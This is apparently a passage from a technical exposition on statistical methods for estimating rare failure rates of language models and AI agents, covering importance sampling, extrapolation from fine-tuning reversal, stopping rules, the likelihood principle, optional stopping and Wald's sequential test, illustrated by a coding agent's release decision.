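The sum of the failures' weights, divided by the number of runs, estimates the original failure rate. Suppose an altered model fails in 10% of 1,000 runs, and each failing response is 1,000 times as probable under the altered model as under the original, so its weight is 0.001. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000, and it is based on 100 failures. Sampling the original model directly would take about a million runs to produce 100 failures.

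*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested the idea on StrongREJECT. For most prompts, importance sampling with 1,000 responses gave about the same estimate as direct sampling with 10,000. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) combines samples from several altered distributions to study unusual outputs, such as very hard-to-read text from a small model trained on children's stories.

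Importance sampling is correct on average if the altered model can produce every response that counts as a failure. This is a frequentist property, and a single estimate can still be far off. If the altered model rarely produces an important kind of failure, most samples miss it and the estimate is too low. When such a failure does appear, its weight can be so large that the estimate is far too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample from the original model and repeatedly shift the budget toward partial responses that look likely to end in failure.

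Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use extrapolation to reduce the dependence on coverage. Their method is for failures that a developer has made rare by further training, known as fine-tuning. It compares the model before and after this training and has three steps:

1. **Amplify.** The method reverses the change that fine-tuning made to the probability of each next word. A setting α controls how far it goes. At α = −1 the result is the fine-tuned model, at α = 0 it is the original, and higher values make the suppressed failure more common.
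2. **Locate.** The evaluator generates responses at several settings without scoring them and measures how far the output distribution has moved. This helps find a range in which the logarithm of the failure rate probably changes in a straight line with α.
3. **Estimate.** The evaluator scores 1,024 responses at one setting in that range. The share of failures gives the rate there, and the word probabilities of the failing responses give the slope of the line, which the evaluator follows back to α = −1.

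In the paper's opening example, Qwen3-8B should compare two secret codes without leaking information through timing. Two thousand direct runs typically find no failure. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 responses failed. With an illustrative slope of 1.5 there, the estimated rate for the fine-tuned model would be about 1 in 32,000. A slope 10% steeper would give less than half that rate, because the line spans 5.5 units of α.

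Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 estimates with direct counts, for rates as low as a few in 100,000, and 37 were within a factor of three. The worst underestimate, which is the dangerous kind of error, was 12% of the measured rate. Another estimate was five times too high. Importance sampling on the same responses was often more accurate, but it failed badly when the amplified model did not reproduce the right failures, in one case giving an estimate that was 1.3% of the measured rate.

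An auditor cannot detect this problem in advance, because only the large direct count would show which failures are missing. The extrapolated estimate also has no guaranteed error rate, and it assumes that the line stays straight between the amplified setting and the real model. The evidence so far comes from short coding tasks with fixed prompts and one family of fine-tuned models. The method also needs access to the word probabilities of both versions.

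### Bounds from output probabilities

The search for harmful responses in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, described earlier, doesn't need this extrapolation. Its lower bound holds with certainty for the tested prompt, given the model's probabilities and the rule for judging harm, so it is neither a frequentist nor a Bayesian guarantee.

This bound can be far below the upper limit from ordinary sampling. For a prompt asking Llama 3.2 how to rob a bank, one setting gave a lower bound of 1.3 in a million and a 95% upper limit of 10%. To establish an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 by search alone, an evaluator would have to find harmless responses that together account for at least 99.9% of the probability. The harmful responses that the search finds can still serve as examples for further safety training.

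### Scoring the estimates

Choosing among these methods requires a way to compare their errors. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that common scoring rules for rare events break down when an estimate is zero, because they divide by the estimate or take its logarithm. The paper proposes a score that stays finite and lets the evaluator choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

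Parulekar and Liu compared methods for estimating how often very small language models, with one to four layers, choose a particular next word. The true rates were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and researchers had measured them beforehand with more than four billion random inputs. Importance sampling over inputs often returned zero for the rarest words. A method that recombines parts of the model's internal activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps, had less bias but more scattered errors.

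The ranking depended on how heavily the score penalized each kind of error. When it penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, Parulekar and Liu's method was best for the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied for the two-layer model. When it penalized underestimates much more, the method that overestimates did better. For a developer deciding whether to release the coding agent, underestimates are usually much worse because they can let an unsafe agent through. The developer might reasonably prefer the less accurate method, and should take an estimate of exactly zero to mean only that the search found nothing.

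## Sufficiency and why the design changes a p-value

The tests and posteriors so far have mostly summarized an evaluation by the number of runs, n, and the number of failures, k. If the runs are independent and share one failure rate, n and k contain all the information in the data about that rate. But an exact p-value also depends on how the developer decided when to stop, so two developers with identical logs can reach opposite conclusions. Frequentists and Bayesians have long disagreed about whether the stopping rule should affect the conclusion.

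### What the count keeps

A statistic is *sufficient* for p if the probability of the full data, given the value of the statistic, does not depend on p. With n fixed, it takes two lines to prove that k is sufficient:

- P(one particular sequence with k failures) = pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ
- P(that sequence | k failures) = pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / [C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ] = 1 / C(n, k)

If the coding agent fails once in 3,000 runs, the failure is equally likely to have occurred on any of them, because the failure rate p cancels once we condition on the number of failures. We therefore learn nothing about p from the failure's position.

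The order of the results can still show that the model is wrong. If the agent failed three times in 3,000 runs, all in the last 100, the developer should suspect that the agent or its inputs changed during the test. Under the model, the probability that three failures would all fall there is about 1 in 28,000. Mayo (2014), in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, points out that principles based on sufficiency apply only when the model is assumed, so a developer who uses the order to check the model does not violate them.

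If the results determine when testing ends, n is random too, and the sufficient statistic is the pair (k, n). Any sequence of results that ends the test still has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, so given k and n, all the sequences that the stopping rule allows are equally likely. The count k is no longer sufficient by itself. For example, if a developer stops at the first failure, k is always 1 and all the information about p is in n.

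This argument requires that the decision to stop depend on p only through the recorded results. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) calls a stopping rule "informative" when it depends on the unknown parameter in some other way. For example, if a developer ends the test because customers have started to report failures, the timing of the stop is evidence about p that k and n leave out.

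The total count also stops being sufficient if the developer repeats prompts that differ in risk. Three failures on one prompt and one failure on each of three prompts give the same total, but they have different likelihoods under a statistical model that lets risk vary by prompt. The developer then needs the failure count for each prompt.

### One log and two p-values

Suppose the coding agent completes 2,999 runs without a failure and fails on run 3,000. One developer planned exactly 3,000 runs, while another planned to run the agent until its first failure. Both test the hypothesis that the failure rate is at least 1 in 1,000.

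With 3,000 planned runs, the results at least as favorable as this one are zero failures and one failure. At a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, their total probability is

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ + 3,000 × 0.001 × 0.999²⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.050 + 0.149 = 0.199

For the developer who stops at the first failure, the results at least as favorable are those in which that failure comes on run 3,000 or later. This happens exactly when the first 2,999 runs are clean, which has probability

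0.999²⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0498

At a 5% error limit, the agent fails the fixed-length test, where the 95% upper bound is 0.158%, and passes the other one, where the bound is just under 0.1%. The second p-value would be the same if the developer had also set a budget of 3,000 runs, because the favorable results would still be those that start with 2,999 clean runs.

The p-values differ because the plans allow different results. In the fixed-length test, the single failure could have come on any of the 3,000 runs, and the result would have been equally favorable. The other plan stops at the first failure, so a failure on run 10 would have ended the test and looked far worse. Because a failure was bound to come eventually under that plan, only its timing counts against the agent.

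The likelihoods, on the other hand, have the same shape:

- 3,000 planned runs: 3,000 × p × (1 − p)²⁹⁹⁹
- Stop at the first failure: p × (1 − p)²⁹⁹⁹

The factor of 3,000 does not involve p, so it cancels when a Bayesian normalizes the posterior. Both developers therefore get the same posterior from any prior chosen without regard to the plan. With the uniform prior, the posterior probability that the agent is safe is 80.1%. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2020), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, give a short general proof for comparing two hypotheses. Given a sequence at which the rule stops, the probability of stopping there is 1 under both hypotheses, so the rule cannot change the odds between them.

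### The design as a choice of prior

Each of these p-values is also a posterior probability under a particular prior. For a fixed n, differentiating the probability of k or fewer failures with respect to p gives

d/dp P(k or fewer failures in n runs) = −n × C(n − 1, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹

Apart from the minus sign, the right side is the density of a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution. When k < n, the probability of k or fewer failures is zero at p = 1, so at any threshold p₀ it equals the area under that density above p₀. Under the beta-binomial update, this distribution is the posterior from a Beta(1, 0) prior.

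If the developer stops at the kth failure, the test lasts at least n runs exactly when the first n − 1 runs contain at most k − 1 failures. Putting those numbers into the same identity gives a Beta(k, n − k) distribution, which is the posterior under Beta(0, 0), the Haldane prior. For the agent that failed on run 3,000:

- 3,000 planned runs: p-value = P(p > 0.001) under Beta(2, 2999) ≈ 0.199
- Stop at the first failure: p-value = P(p > 0.001) under Beta(1, 2999) ≈ 0.0498

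Fixing the number of runs instead of stopping at a failure changes the p-value in the same way as adding one imaginary failure to the data. The Beta(0, 0) density is the Beta(1, 0) density multiplied by 1/p, and 1/p is proportional to the average number of runs until a failure.

This does not mean that the agent is unsafe with probability 19.9% or 4.98%. Both priors are *improper*: the area under the density is infinite. Beta(1, 0) puts infinite weight near a failure rate of 100%, and Beta(0, 0) puts it near both 0% and 100%. Few developers would say that either prior describes what they believed before testing. Still, the identity shows how much the design matters on a Bayesian scale. The design, like the choice between default priors, matters most when failures are few.

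### Unbiased estimates

An estimator is *unbiased* if its average over repeated evaluations equals p. A crude example reports 1 if the first run fails and 0 otherwise. The first run fails with probability p, so this estimator is unbiased, though it is useless in any single evaluation. Averaging it over all the orders of runs that fit the sufficient statistic keeps it unbiased and removes the noise that comes from the order.

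With n fixed, k failures are equally likely to occupy any of the n positions, so the first run is a failure with probability k/n. If the developer stops at the kth failure, the last run must be a failure, and the other k − 1 are spread evenly over the first n − 1 runs. For k of at least 2, the estimate is then

(k − 1) / (n − 1)

If the third failure comes on run 3,000, the unbiased estimate of the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 when the plan was to do 3,000 runs, and 0.67 in 1,000 when the plan was to stop at the third failure. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) describes the same effect in particle physics, where two people each see 10 successes in 100 trials but get unbiased estimates of 10% and 9.1% because they used different stopping rules.

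The estimate is absurd if the test stops at the first failure. The last run is then the only failure, so the first run failed only if it was also the last. The estimate is therefore 100% if the agent fails on its first run and zero otherwise. It is zero for the agent that failed on run 3,000, even though the rate can't be zero if the agent has failed.

This plan has no other unbiased estimator. If f(n) is the estimate after n runs, being unbiased requires f(1) + f(2)(1 − p) + f(3)(1 − p)² + ... = 1 for every p, which forces f(1) = 1 and all the rest to be zero. The ordinary ratio 1/n is biased upward. For an agent that fails in 1 of 1,000 runs, the ratio averages about 6.9 in 1,000, because early failures produce very large ratios. Unbiasedness alone is not a good enough reason to choose an estimator for a safety claim.

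### The likelihood principle and Birnbaum's theorem

Under the *likelihood principle*, two sets of data carry the same evidence about a parameter if their likelihoods are proportional. The two developers' data meet this condition, so anyone who accepts the principle must draw the same conclusion about p from both. Exact p-values, confidence bounds and unbiased estimates violate the principle.

The principle has intuitive appeal. A developer who forgot the plan could not recover it from the log of 3,000 runs, and so could not calculate a p-value. It seems odd for evidence about an agent to depend on what its tester would have done if the results had been different.

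In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum offered a more formal argument. He derived the likelihood principle from two principles that many frequentists accept:

- **Sufficiency.** Two results of the same experiment carry the same evidence if a sufficient statistic has the same value for both.
- **Conditionality.** If a coin toss decides which of two experiments to perform, the evidence is the same as if the chosen experiment had been the only one considered.

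The usual illustration of conditionality, as Mayo recounts, comes from a 1958 paper by David Cox. A coin toss determines whether a scientist measures something with a precise instrument or a very imprecise one. Once the scientist knows that the measurement came from the imprecise instrument, the precision of the other one seems irrelevant.

*A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem* (Peña and Berger, 2017) describes the proof as a chain of applications of the two principles. Suppose we flip a fair coin to choose between the two plans for testing the coding agent. If it lands heads, we do 3,000 runs, and if it lands tails, we stop at the first failure. Consider the results "heads, one failure in 3,000 runs" and "tails, first failure on run 3,000".

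1. By conditionality, the heads result carries the same evidence as one failure in a test planned for 3,000 runs.
2. Given that one of these two results occurred, the probability that it was heads is 3,000/3,001, whatever p is. A statistic that merges them and reports every other result in full is therefore sufficient. By sufficiency, they carry the same evidence.
3. By conditionality again, the tails result carries the same evidence as a first failure on run 3,000 in a test planned to stop there.

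The two original tests therefore carry the same evidence, even though their p-values are 0.199 and 0.0498. The same steps work for any two results with proportional likelihoods.

Proper Bayesians do not need this theorem because, as Evans (2014) notes in a discussion of Mayo's paper, a form of the likelihood principle already follows for them from conditional probability. The theorem matters because it seems to require frequentists to accept the principle.

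### Objections and replies

Birnbaum later rejected the likelihood principle. Mayo's *Rejoinder* (2014) traces the change through his later papers. By 1968 he found the principle plausible only when the parameter has just two possible values, specified beforehand. He objected that it allows interpretations that are seriously misleading with high probability. In 1975 he blamed his own version of conditionality for "the monster of the likelihood axiom". He preferred what he called the *confidence concept*, under which a method should rarely report strong evidence against a true hypothesis. But he never developed it into a complete theory, and *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024) concludes from his papers that he had largely despaired of finding a satisfactory frequentist account of evidence.

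Mayo argues that Birnbaum's proof fails. In the coin-toss experiment, a frequentist can satisfy sufficiency by reporting the average of the two p-values, about 0.124, for both results. Conditionality instead requires reporting 0.199 after heads and 0.0498 after tails. In her view, the proof requires the frequentist to do both for the same result, which is a contradiction unless the two p-values are equal.

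Dawid (2014), in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, replies that Mayo has changed the conditionality principle. Birnbaum's version requires the same conclusion from the coin-toss experiment as from the single experiment, without preferring either calculation. Mayo answers that she uses Birnbaum's own definition. Peña and Berger instead say that the two differ on sufficiency, which Mayo applies to the output of a method and Birnbaum applies to the conclusion that someone finally draws. A frequentist who reports 0.199 after heads and 0.0498 after tails violates Birnbaum's version of sufficiency, because the sufficient statistic does not distinguish the two results.

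The logic is no longer in serious doubt. *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams* (Lincovil Curivil and Patriota, 2026) proves a version of the theorem for models with finitely many outcomes and parameter values, using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It also shows that a standard p-value satisfies sufficiency but not conditionality. According to the paper, it is still an open question whether conditionality should be an equality. Some statisticians think that conditioning on the chosen experiment improves the evidence rather than leaving it unchanged, in which case the chain of equalities no longer holds. Dawid considers restricting the principles logically sound but ad hoc.

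Vos (2026), in *Strong Likelihood Principle*, objects to the principle rather than the proof. The two plans produce different families of probability distributions that share the symbol p. Vos argues that comparing their likelihoods is like treating 50 Canadian dollars and 50 US dollars as equal because the numbers match. The families also differ in *Fisher information*, a measure of how precisely an experiment can be expected to determine a parameter. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a plan to stop at the first failure lasts 1,000 runs on average, so it has a third of the Fisher information of a plan fixed at 3,000 runs.

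The currency analogy does not fit this example well because p is the same quantity under both plans, namely the chance that the agent fails on a run from the target distribution. Fisher information is an average over results that have not yet occurred. It is a good reason to prefer one plan before testing, but a supporter of the likelihood principle can accept that and still treat the finished logs as equal evidence.

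The frequentist case is stronger for the pass rule. If the developers must treat their logs alike, they have to pass both agents or fail both. Passing agents with one failure in 3,000 planned runs would let through 20% of those whose failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000. Failing both would keep the error below 5%, but good agents would pass less often under the plan that stops at the first failure. With the fixed-length p-value, an agent tested under that plan would have to run without failure until at least run 4,742, and one that fails in 1 of 10,000 runs would pass 62% of the time instead of 74%. The error rate depends on the whole plan, so a rule that ignores the plan cannot make full use of the 5% limit. The conflict is sharper when a developer watches the results and stops at a favorable moment, which can push the error well above 5%.

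This case does not require a claim about evidence. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) notes that a strict follower of Neyman and Pearson treats a p-value only as an input to a decision. The likelihood principle concerns evidence, so it does not prohibit a pass rule with a 5% cap. But it does undermine the further claim that the evidence of safety is stronger for an agent with a p-value of 0.0498 than for one with the same log and a p-value of 0.199.

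### Jeffreys' prior depends on the design too

Some Bayesians break the likelihood principle as well. Jeffreys' rule sets the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which depends on the plan. Sun and Berger (2008), in *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation*, show that when the number of runs is random, the rule multiplies the usual prior by the square root of the expected number of runs. If the developer stops at the kth failure, that number is k/p, so the prior becomes

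1/√[p(1 − p)] × 1/√p = 1/[p√(1 − p)]

This is Beta(0, ½), which is also improper. A test that stops at a failure always includes at least one failure, so the posterior is always proper. With a fixed number of runs and no failures, the posterior would be improper, as it is with the Haldane prior.

The choice changes the verdict for the agent that failed on run 3,000:

| Plan | p-value | Prior that reproduces the p-value | Jeffreys' prior | Probability that the agent is safe under Jeffreys' prior |
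|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 runs | 0.199 | Beta(1, 0) | Beta(½, ½) | 88.9% |
| Stop at the first failure | 0.0498 | Beta(0, 0) | Beta(0, ½) | 95.0% |

A developer who requires 95% would pass the agent under one plan and fail it under the other, just as with the p-values.

Supporters of such priors accept this. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* quotes George Box and George Tiao, who found it "much less surprising than the claim that they ought to agree". *Modification of Bayesian Updating where Continuous Parameters have Differing Relationships* (2013) defends these priors by arguing that a default prior should reflect how informative the experiment is likely to be at each value of the parameter. The paper also found that the actual coverage of credible intervals was closer to the stated level when each design used its own Jeffreys' prior.

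The coding agent shows the same pattern. If its true rate is 1 in 1,000 and the developer stops at the first failure, the 95% upper limit from Beta(0, ½) covers that rate 95% of the time. The limit from Beta(½, ½) covers it 98% of the time, so it is higher than it needs to be. The design-dependent prior has better frequentist coverage, but *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) points out that it does not express a real belief about the parameter. A belief about how often an agent fails should not change because its tester chose a different stopping rule. Because Jeffreys' prior depends on that rule, a developer who uses it has to fix the rule in advance and report it, as a frequentist would.

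## Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose the developer plans the clean test of 2,995 runs and the agent fails once. Under the plan, the agent does not pass. But a test of 4,742 runs with one failure allowed also has a 5% error rate, so the developer does another 1,747 runs, sees no more failures and reports a pass. Statisticians call it *optional stopping* when someone uses the results so far to decide whether to keep collecting data.

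### The cost of a second chance

An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 now has two ways to pass:

- It completes the first 2,995 runs without a failure, which has a probability of 5.0%.
- It fails once in those runs (15.0%) and then completes 1,747 more without a failure (17.4%), which has a combined probability of 2.6%.

The total error is 7.6%, although each test alone has an error of 5%. The extension is tempting because it also helps good agents. With it, an agent that fails in 1 of 10,000 runs passes 93% of the time, up from 74%, and the developer rarely has to do the extra runs.

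If the developer extends again, to 6,294 runs with two failures and then to 7,752 with three, the error rises to 10.8%. With ten such chances to stop, the last at about 15,700 runs with nine failures, it reaches 15.6%. Checking the p-value after every run gives the same figures, because for any given number of failures, the p-value falls with each clean run and first drops below 5% at these sample sizes.

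Repeated testing also raises the false positive rate in other fields. Sanborn and Hills (2014), in *Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests*, give the chance of rejecting a true hypothesis as 5% with one test, 8% with two, 14% with five and 32% with fifty. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated a two-group comparison with 100 unadjusted looks at the data and got false positives 37.6% of the time. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* (2016) says that leaving the stopping rule out of the analysis is "really no better than making up data" from a frequentist perspective.

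If the developer can extend the test without limit, an agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 will almost certainly pass eventually. After a million runs, it should have about 1,000 failures, with a standard deviation of about 32, and it passes if it has roughly 950 or fewer. If the developer then does a hundred times as many runs, the first million make up only 1% of the total, so the agent gets another, nearly independent 5% chance of passing. Enough of these extensions make at least one pass almost certain, although the number of runs soon becomes impractically large. An agent with a higher failure rate, however, may never pass, because its excess failures grow in proportion to the number of runs, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number.

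### Planning the looks in advance

Frequentists fix this by dividing the 5% among the looks before testing starts. The chance of passing on at least one look can't exceed the sum of the chances for each look, so two looks at 2.5% each keep the total within 5%. Clinical researchers use refined versions of this idea, called *group-sequential designs*.

For the coding agent, a 2.5% error with no failures allowed takes 3,688 runs. A separate 2.5% test with one failure allowed would take 5,570. The second look can come earlier than that, because some of the results that would pass it have already passed the first. What matters is the additional chance of passing:

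P(1 failure in 3,688 runs) × P(no failure in the next m runs) = 9.2% × 0.999ᵐ

This falls to 2.5% when m is 1,304. The developer therefore passes the agent after 3,688 clean runs, or after 4,992 runs if the only failure came in the first 3,688. An agent at the threshold passes 5.0% of the time in total.

The option to stop early only slightly lowers the chance of passing. An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 passes 91.5% of the time and needs about 4,020 runs on average. The fixed plan with one failure allowed passes it 91.8% of the time but always takes 4,742 runs. The developer can also divide the error unequally between the two looks. Giving 4% to the first look moves it up to 3,218 runs but delays the second to 5,770.

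The developer who planned 2,995 clean runs and then saw a failure cannot use this repair, because that plan used the entire 5% error allowance on its only look at the data.

### The Bayesian claim and Rouder's simulation

Many Bayesians think none of this is necessary. Edwards, Lindman and Savage wrote in 1963 that "the rules governing when data collection stops are irrelevant to data interpretation". They thought it appropriate for researchers to collect data until they had proven a point or run out of money or patience. In *Optional stopping*, Rouder (2014) quotes them in support and uses simulations to show psychologists what the claim means.

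Rouder compared two hypotheses, one with no effect and one with an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, and gave them equal prior probability. Rouder simulated 20,000 experiments under each hypothesis, with ten observations per experiment, and calculated the posterior odds for each experiment. Rouder then selected the experiments whose odds were about 3.5 to 1 in favor of no effect. If the posterior odds are accurate, about 3.5 times as many of these experiments should come from the no-effect hypothesis as from the other. In the simulation, 3,072 came from the no-effect hypothesis and 858 from the other, a ratio of 3.6.

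Next, Rouder let each experiment continue until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or it had 25 observations. This changed the distribution of the final odds, which bunched up around 10 to 1. But among the experiments that ended with any given odds, the two hypotheses were still true in the ratio given by those odds. This property is called *calibration*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain.

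The reason is that if two hypotheses start out equally probable, a sequence of results that ends with odds of 10 to 1 must be ten times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. This is true whatever rule ended the experiment, and adding up the probabilities of all such sequences leaves the ratio unchanged.

In another of Rouder's simulations, sampling stopped as soon as the p-value fell below 0.05 or the experiment had 25 observations. The posterior odds remained calibrated, but when there was no effect, 11.5% of experiments reached a p-value below 0.05, more than twice the nominal rate. The stopping rule could raise the error rate without affecting calibration because the error rate is how often the test gives a false positive when there is no effect, whereas calibration depends on how often each hypothesis is true among experiments with the same posterior odds.

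### Three meanings of "handling" optional stopping

Hendriksen and colleagues found that people who say that Bayesian methods handle optional stopping mean at least three different things:

- **The same answer under any rule.** This is why the two developers with identical logs had the same posterior.
- **Calibration.** Among evaluations that report 95%, the conclusion is right 95% of the time, on average over the prior.
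- **Error control at each fixed rate.** Whatever the agent's true unsafe rate, its chance of ever passing stays below a stated limit.

The first two properties hold for any prior that the evaluator fixes in advance without regard to the stopping rule. Error control is harder to get, but it holds if the unsafe hypothesis is a single rate. Suppose the developer compares failure rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and passes the agent once the data are 20 times more probable under the lower rate, which takes 3,327 runs if there are no failures. If the agent's true rate is 1 in 1,000, this likelihood ratio averages 1 at whatever point the developer stops. The probability that the ratio is 20 or more can't exceed 1 in 20, because otherwise its average would exceed 1. The probability of passing such an agent therefore stays within 5% however often the developer checks the data.

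That limit depends on the likelihood ratio, not the posterior. If only 10% of candidates are unsafe, a likelihood ratio of about 2.1 is enough for a 95% posterior that a candidate is safe, and the same argument limits the error only to 47%.

When the unsafe hypothesis covers a range of rates, as it does for the coding agent, Hendriksen and colleagues show that the limit holds only on average over the prior. It can fail badly at a particular rate, as it does under the uniform prior. Before testing, that prior gives odds of 999 to 1 against the agent being safe, so a 95% posterior requires evidence that shifts the odds by a factor of 18,981. An unsafe agent whose rate is drawn from this prior therefore has at most a 1 in 18,981 chance of ever passing, but an agent that fails at exactly 1 in 1,000 is almost certain to pass eventually. The average is tiny because nearly all of the unsafe rates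 in a uniform prior are high, such as 20% or 60%, and an agent with a rate like that would be caught within a few runs.

Hendriksen and colleagues think the first two properties may be enough for exploratory research. For high-stakes decisions, such as whether a drug goes on the market, they expect most researchers to want error control at every rate, since few fully believe their priors. A decision to release an AI agent seems closer to the high-stakes case.

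### Simulations with default priors

Rouder's simulations drew the true effects from the same prior that the analysis used. In *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, de Heide and Grünwald (2018) asked what happens when the true value is fixed instead. They use the term *strong calibration* for the stricter requirement that the odds be right at each fixed value.

In one example, De Heide and Grünwald tested whether a new fertilizer changes the average height of wheat from its usual 1 meter. They used a common default prior for the size of the effect. When the true effects came from that prior, the odds were calibrated with and without optional stopping. They then fixed the true average under the new fertilizer at 1.3 meters. With ten observations, the odds were somewhat off. When sampling continued until the odds reached 10 to 1 or there were 25 observations, the error was much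 larger, and experiments that stopped early reported odds that were too high on average.

The appendix has an example with yes-or-no data, which is closer to failure counts. It tests whether men and women differ in how often they vote for the Democrats. In the simulation, the true share was either 50% for both groups, or 45% for men and 55% for women. With 100 people in each group, the reported odds roughly matched the true ones, but under optional stopping they no longer did. In a second version, with 25 people per group and different voting shares, the odds were off even with a fixed sample, and optional stopping made them worse. When de Heide and Grünwald drew the voting shares from the default prior instead, the odds were calibrated again in both designs, as the theory predicts.

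They trace the problem to default priors that people use without believing them. To test this, they asked several Bayesians who use Jeffreys' prior whether they would accept a bet that is favorable under that prior. Most declined the bet, which pays 11 cents if an unknown rate is within 0.01 of either 0 or 1 and costs 100 cents if the rate is between 0.49 and 0.51.

Some priors do give strong calibration. The standard default prior for an unknown variance does, because rescaling all the measurements leaves the comparison between hypotheses unchanged. The published version of the paper, *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*, says that the model for yes-or-no outcomes lacks such a symmetry, and that no known prior for its rate gives strong calibration. Good simulation results for tests of averages, which the paper also discusses, therefore don't carry over to failure rates.

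For a failure rate, a beta prior with parameters fixed in advance gives the same posterior for the same data under any stopping rule, and that posterior is calibrated on average over the prior. This does not guarantee correct odds or limited error at each individual rate. Jeffreys' prior depends on the stopping rule, so an evaluator who hasn't decided when to stop can't say which version applies, and calibration isn't defined. Using Beta(½, ½) under every stopping rule avoids this problem, but makes it an ordinary fixed prior without Jeffreys' justification.

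### Stopping at a 95% posterior

Suppose the developer starts with a uniform prior, updates it after every run and passes the agent as soon as the posterior probability that it is safe reaches 95%. The agent passes after 2,994 runs with no failures, 4,741 with one, 6,293 with two or 7,751 with three, always one run fewer than in the corresponding frequentist test. In practice, this is the same as watching the p-value and stopping when it drops below 5%.

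| True failure rate | Passes 2,995 clean runs | Passes 7,752 runs with up to 3 failures | Reaches a 95% posterior within 7,751 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 46% | 55% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 0.25% | 0.01% | 0.31% |

The developer can still truthfully report a 95% posterior. If agents' failure rates followed the uniform prior, about 95% of the agents that pass would be safe.

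A regulator could object that the agents submitted for release don't follow that prior. Suppose half of them fail in 1 of 2,000 runs and half in 1 of 1,000. Then only 84% of the agents that pass would be safe. This gap comes from the prior being wrong for these agents, not from optional stopping, since the figure for the clean test with a fixed 2,995 runs is 82%.

The regulator also objects to stopping when the result looks good, because an agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 then has a 10.8% chance of passing, more than twice what a 5% rule allows. That chance keeps growing if the developer can pay for more runs. The posterior doesn't protect against this, because it describes an average over agents and the regulator has to decide about one. The developer could reply that the increase is largest where a mistake matters least, because an agent at the threshold barely misses the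 requirement, and one with twice the permitted rate still passes only 0.31% of the time. That is a reasonable argument about expected harm, but it would still be false to claim that the procedure passes unsafe agents at most 5% of the time.

Drug regulation offers a compromise. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration released draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics*. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, a company may set its Bayesian success criterion so that the frequentist error rate stays within a limit such as 2.5%, or may rely directly on the posterior. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) adds that companies should work out in advance how a trial design would perform, often by simulation.

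The coding agent's developer could do the same by raising the pass mark from 95% to 97.5% and stopping after at most 7,751 runs. To pass, the agent would then need 3,687 runs with no failures, 5,569 with one or about 7,220 with two. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass 4.9% of the time, even if the developer checked the posterior after every run. But an agent with a rate of 1 in 2,000 would pass only about 36% of the time, down from 55%. Without the limit on runs, an agent with a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would eventually reach any pass mark below 100%, so a developer who wants to continue indefinitely needs a test that remains valid whenever they stop.

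## Tests that stay valid whenever they stop

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that checks the evidence after every observation. Later statisticians extended it into tests that can run for as long as the developer likes.

### Wald's sequential test

Wald's test compares two fixed failure rates. For the coding agent, these could be 1 in 1,000 (unsafe) and 1 in 10,000 (safe). After every run, the developer updates the likelihood ratio in favor of the safe rate. The agent passes if the ratio reaches an upper boundary and fails if it drops to a lower one. Otherwise the developer runs the agent again.

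*AgentAssay* (2026) applies this test to the pass rates of AI agents. In the coding agent's terms, let α be the tolerated chance of passing an unsafe agent and β the tolerated chance of failing a safe one. Wald's boundaries are then

- upper boundary: (1 − β) / α
- lower boundary: β / (1 − α)

With α at 5% and β at 20%, the boundaries are 16 and 0.21. The agent passes after 3,079 clean runs. A failure in the first 827 runs ends the test, but the developer can continue after a later one.

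An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 passes this test 89% of the time and needs about 3,350 runs on average. The fixed plan that allows one failure passes 92% of such agents but takes 4,742 runs. *AgentAssay* cites a theorem by Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz that no test with error rates this low can use fewer runs on average at either of the two failure rates.

*AgentAssay* also says that the boundaries keep the two error rates within α and β. That is slightly too strong, because Wald's formulas are approximations. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 passes this version of the test 5.6% of the time. Raising the upper boundary to 1/α, which is 20 here, keeps that error rate within 5%, even if the developer removes the lower boundary and keeps testing indefinitely.

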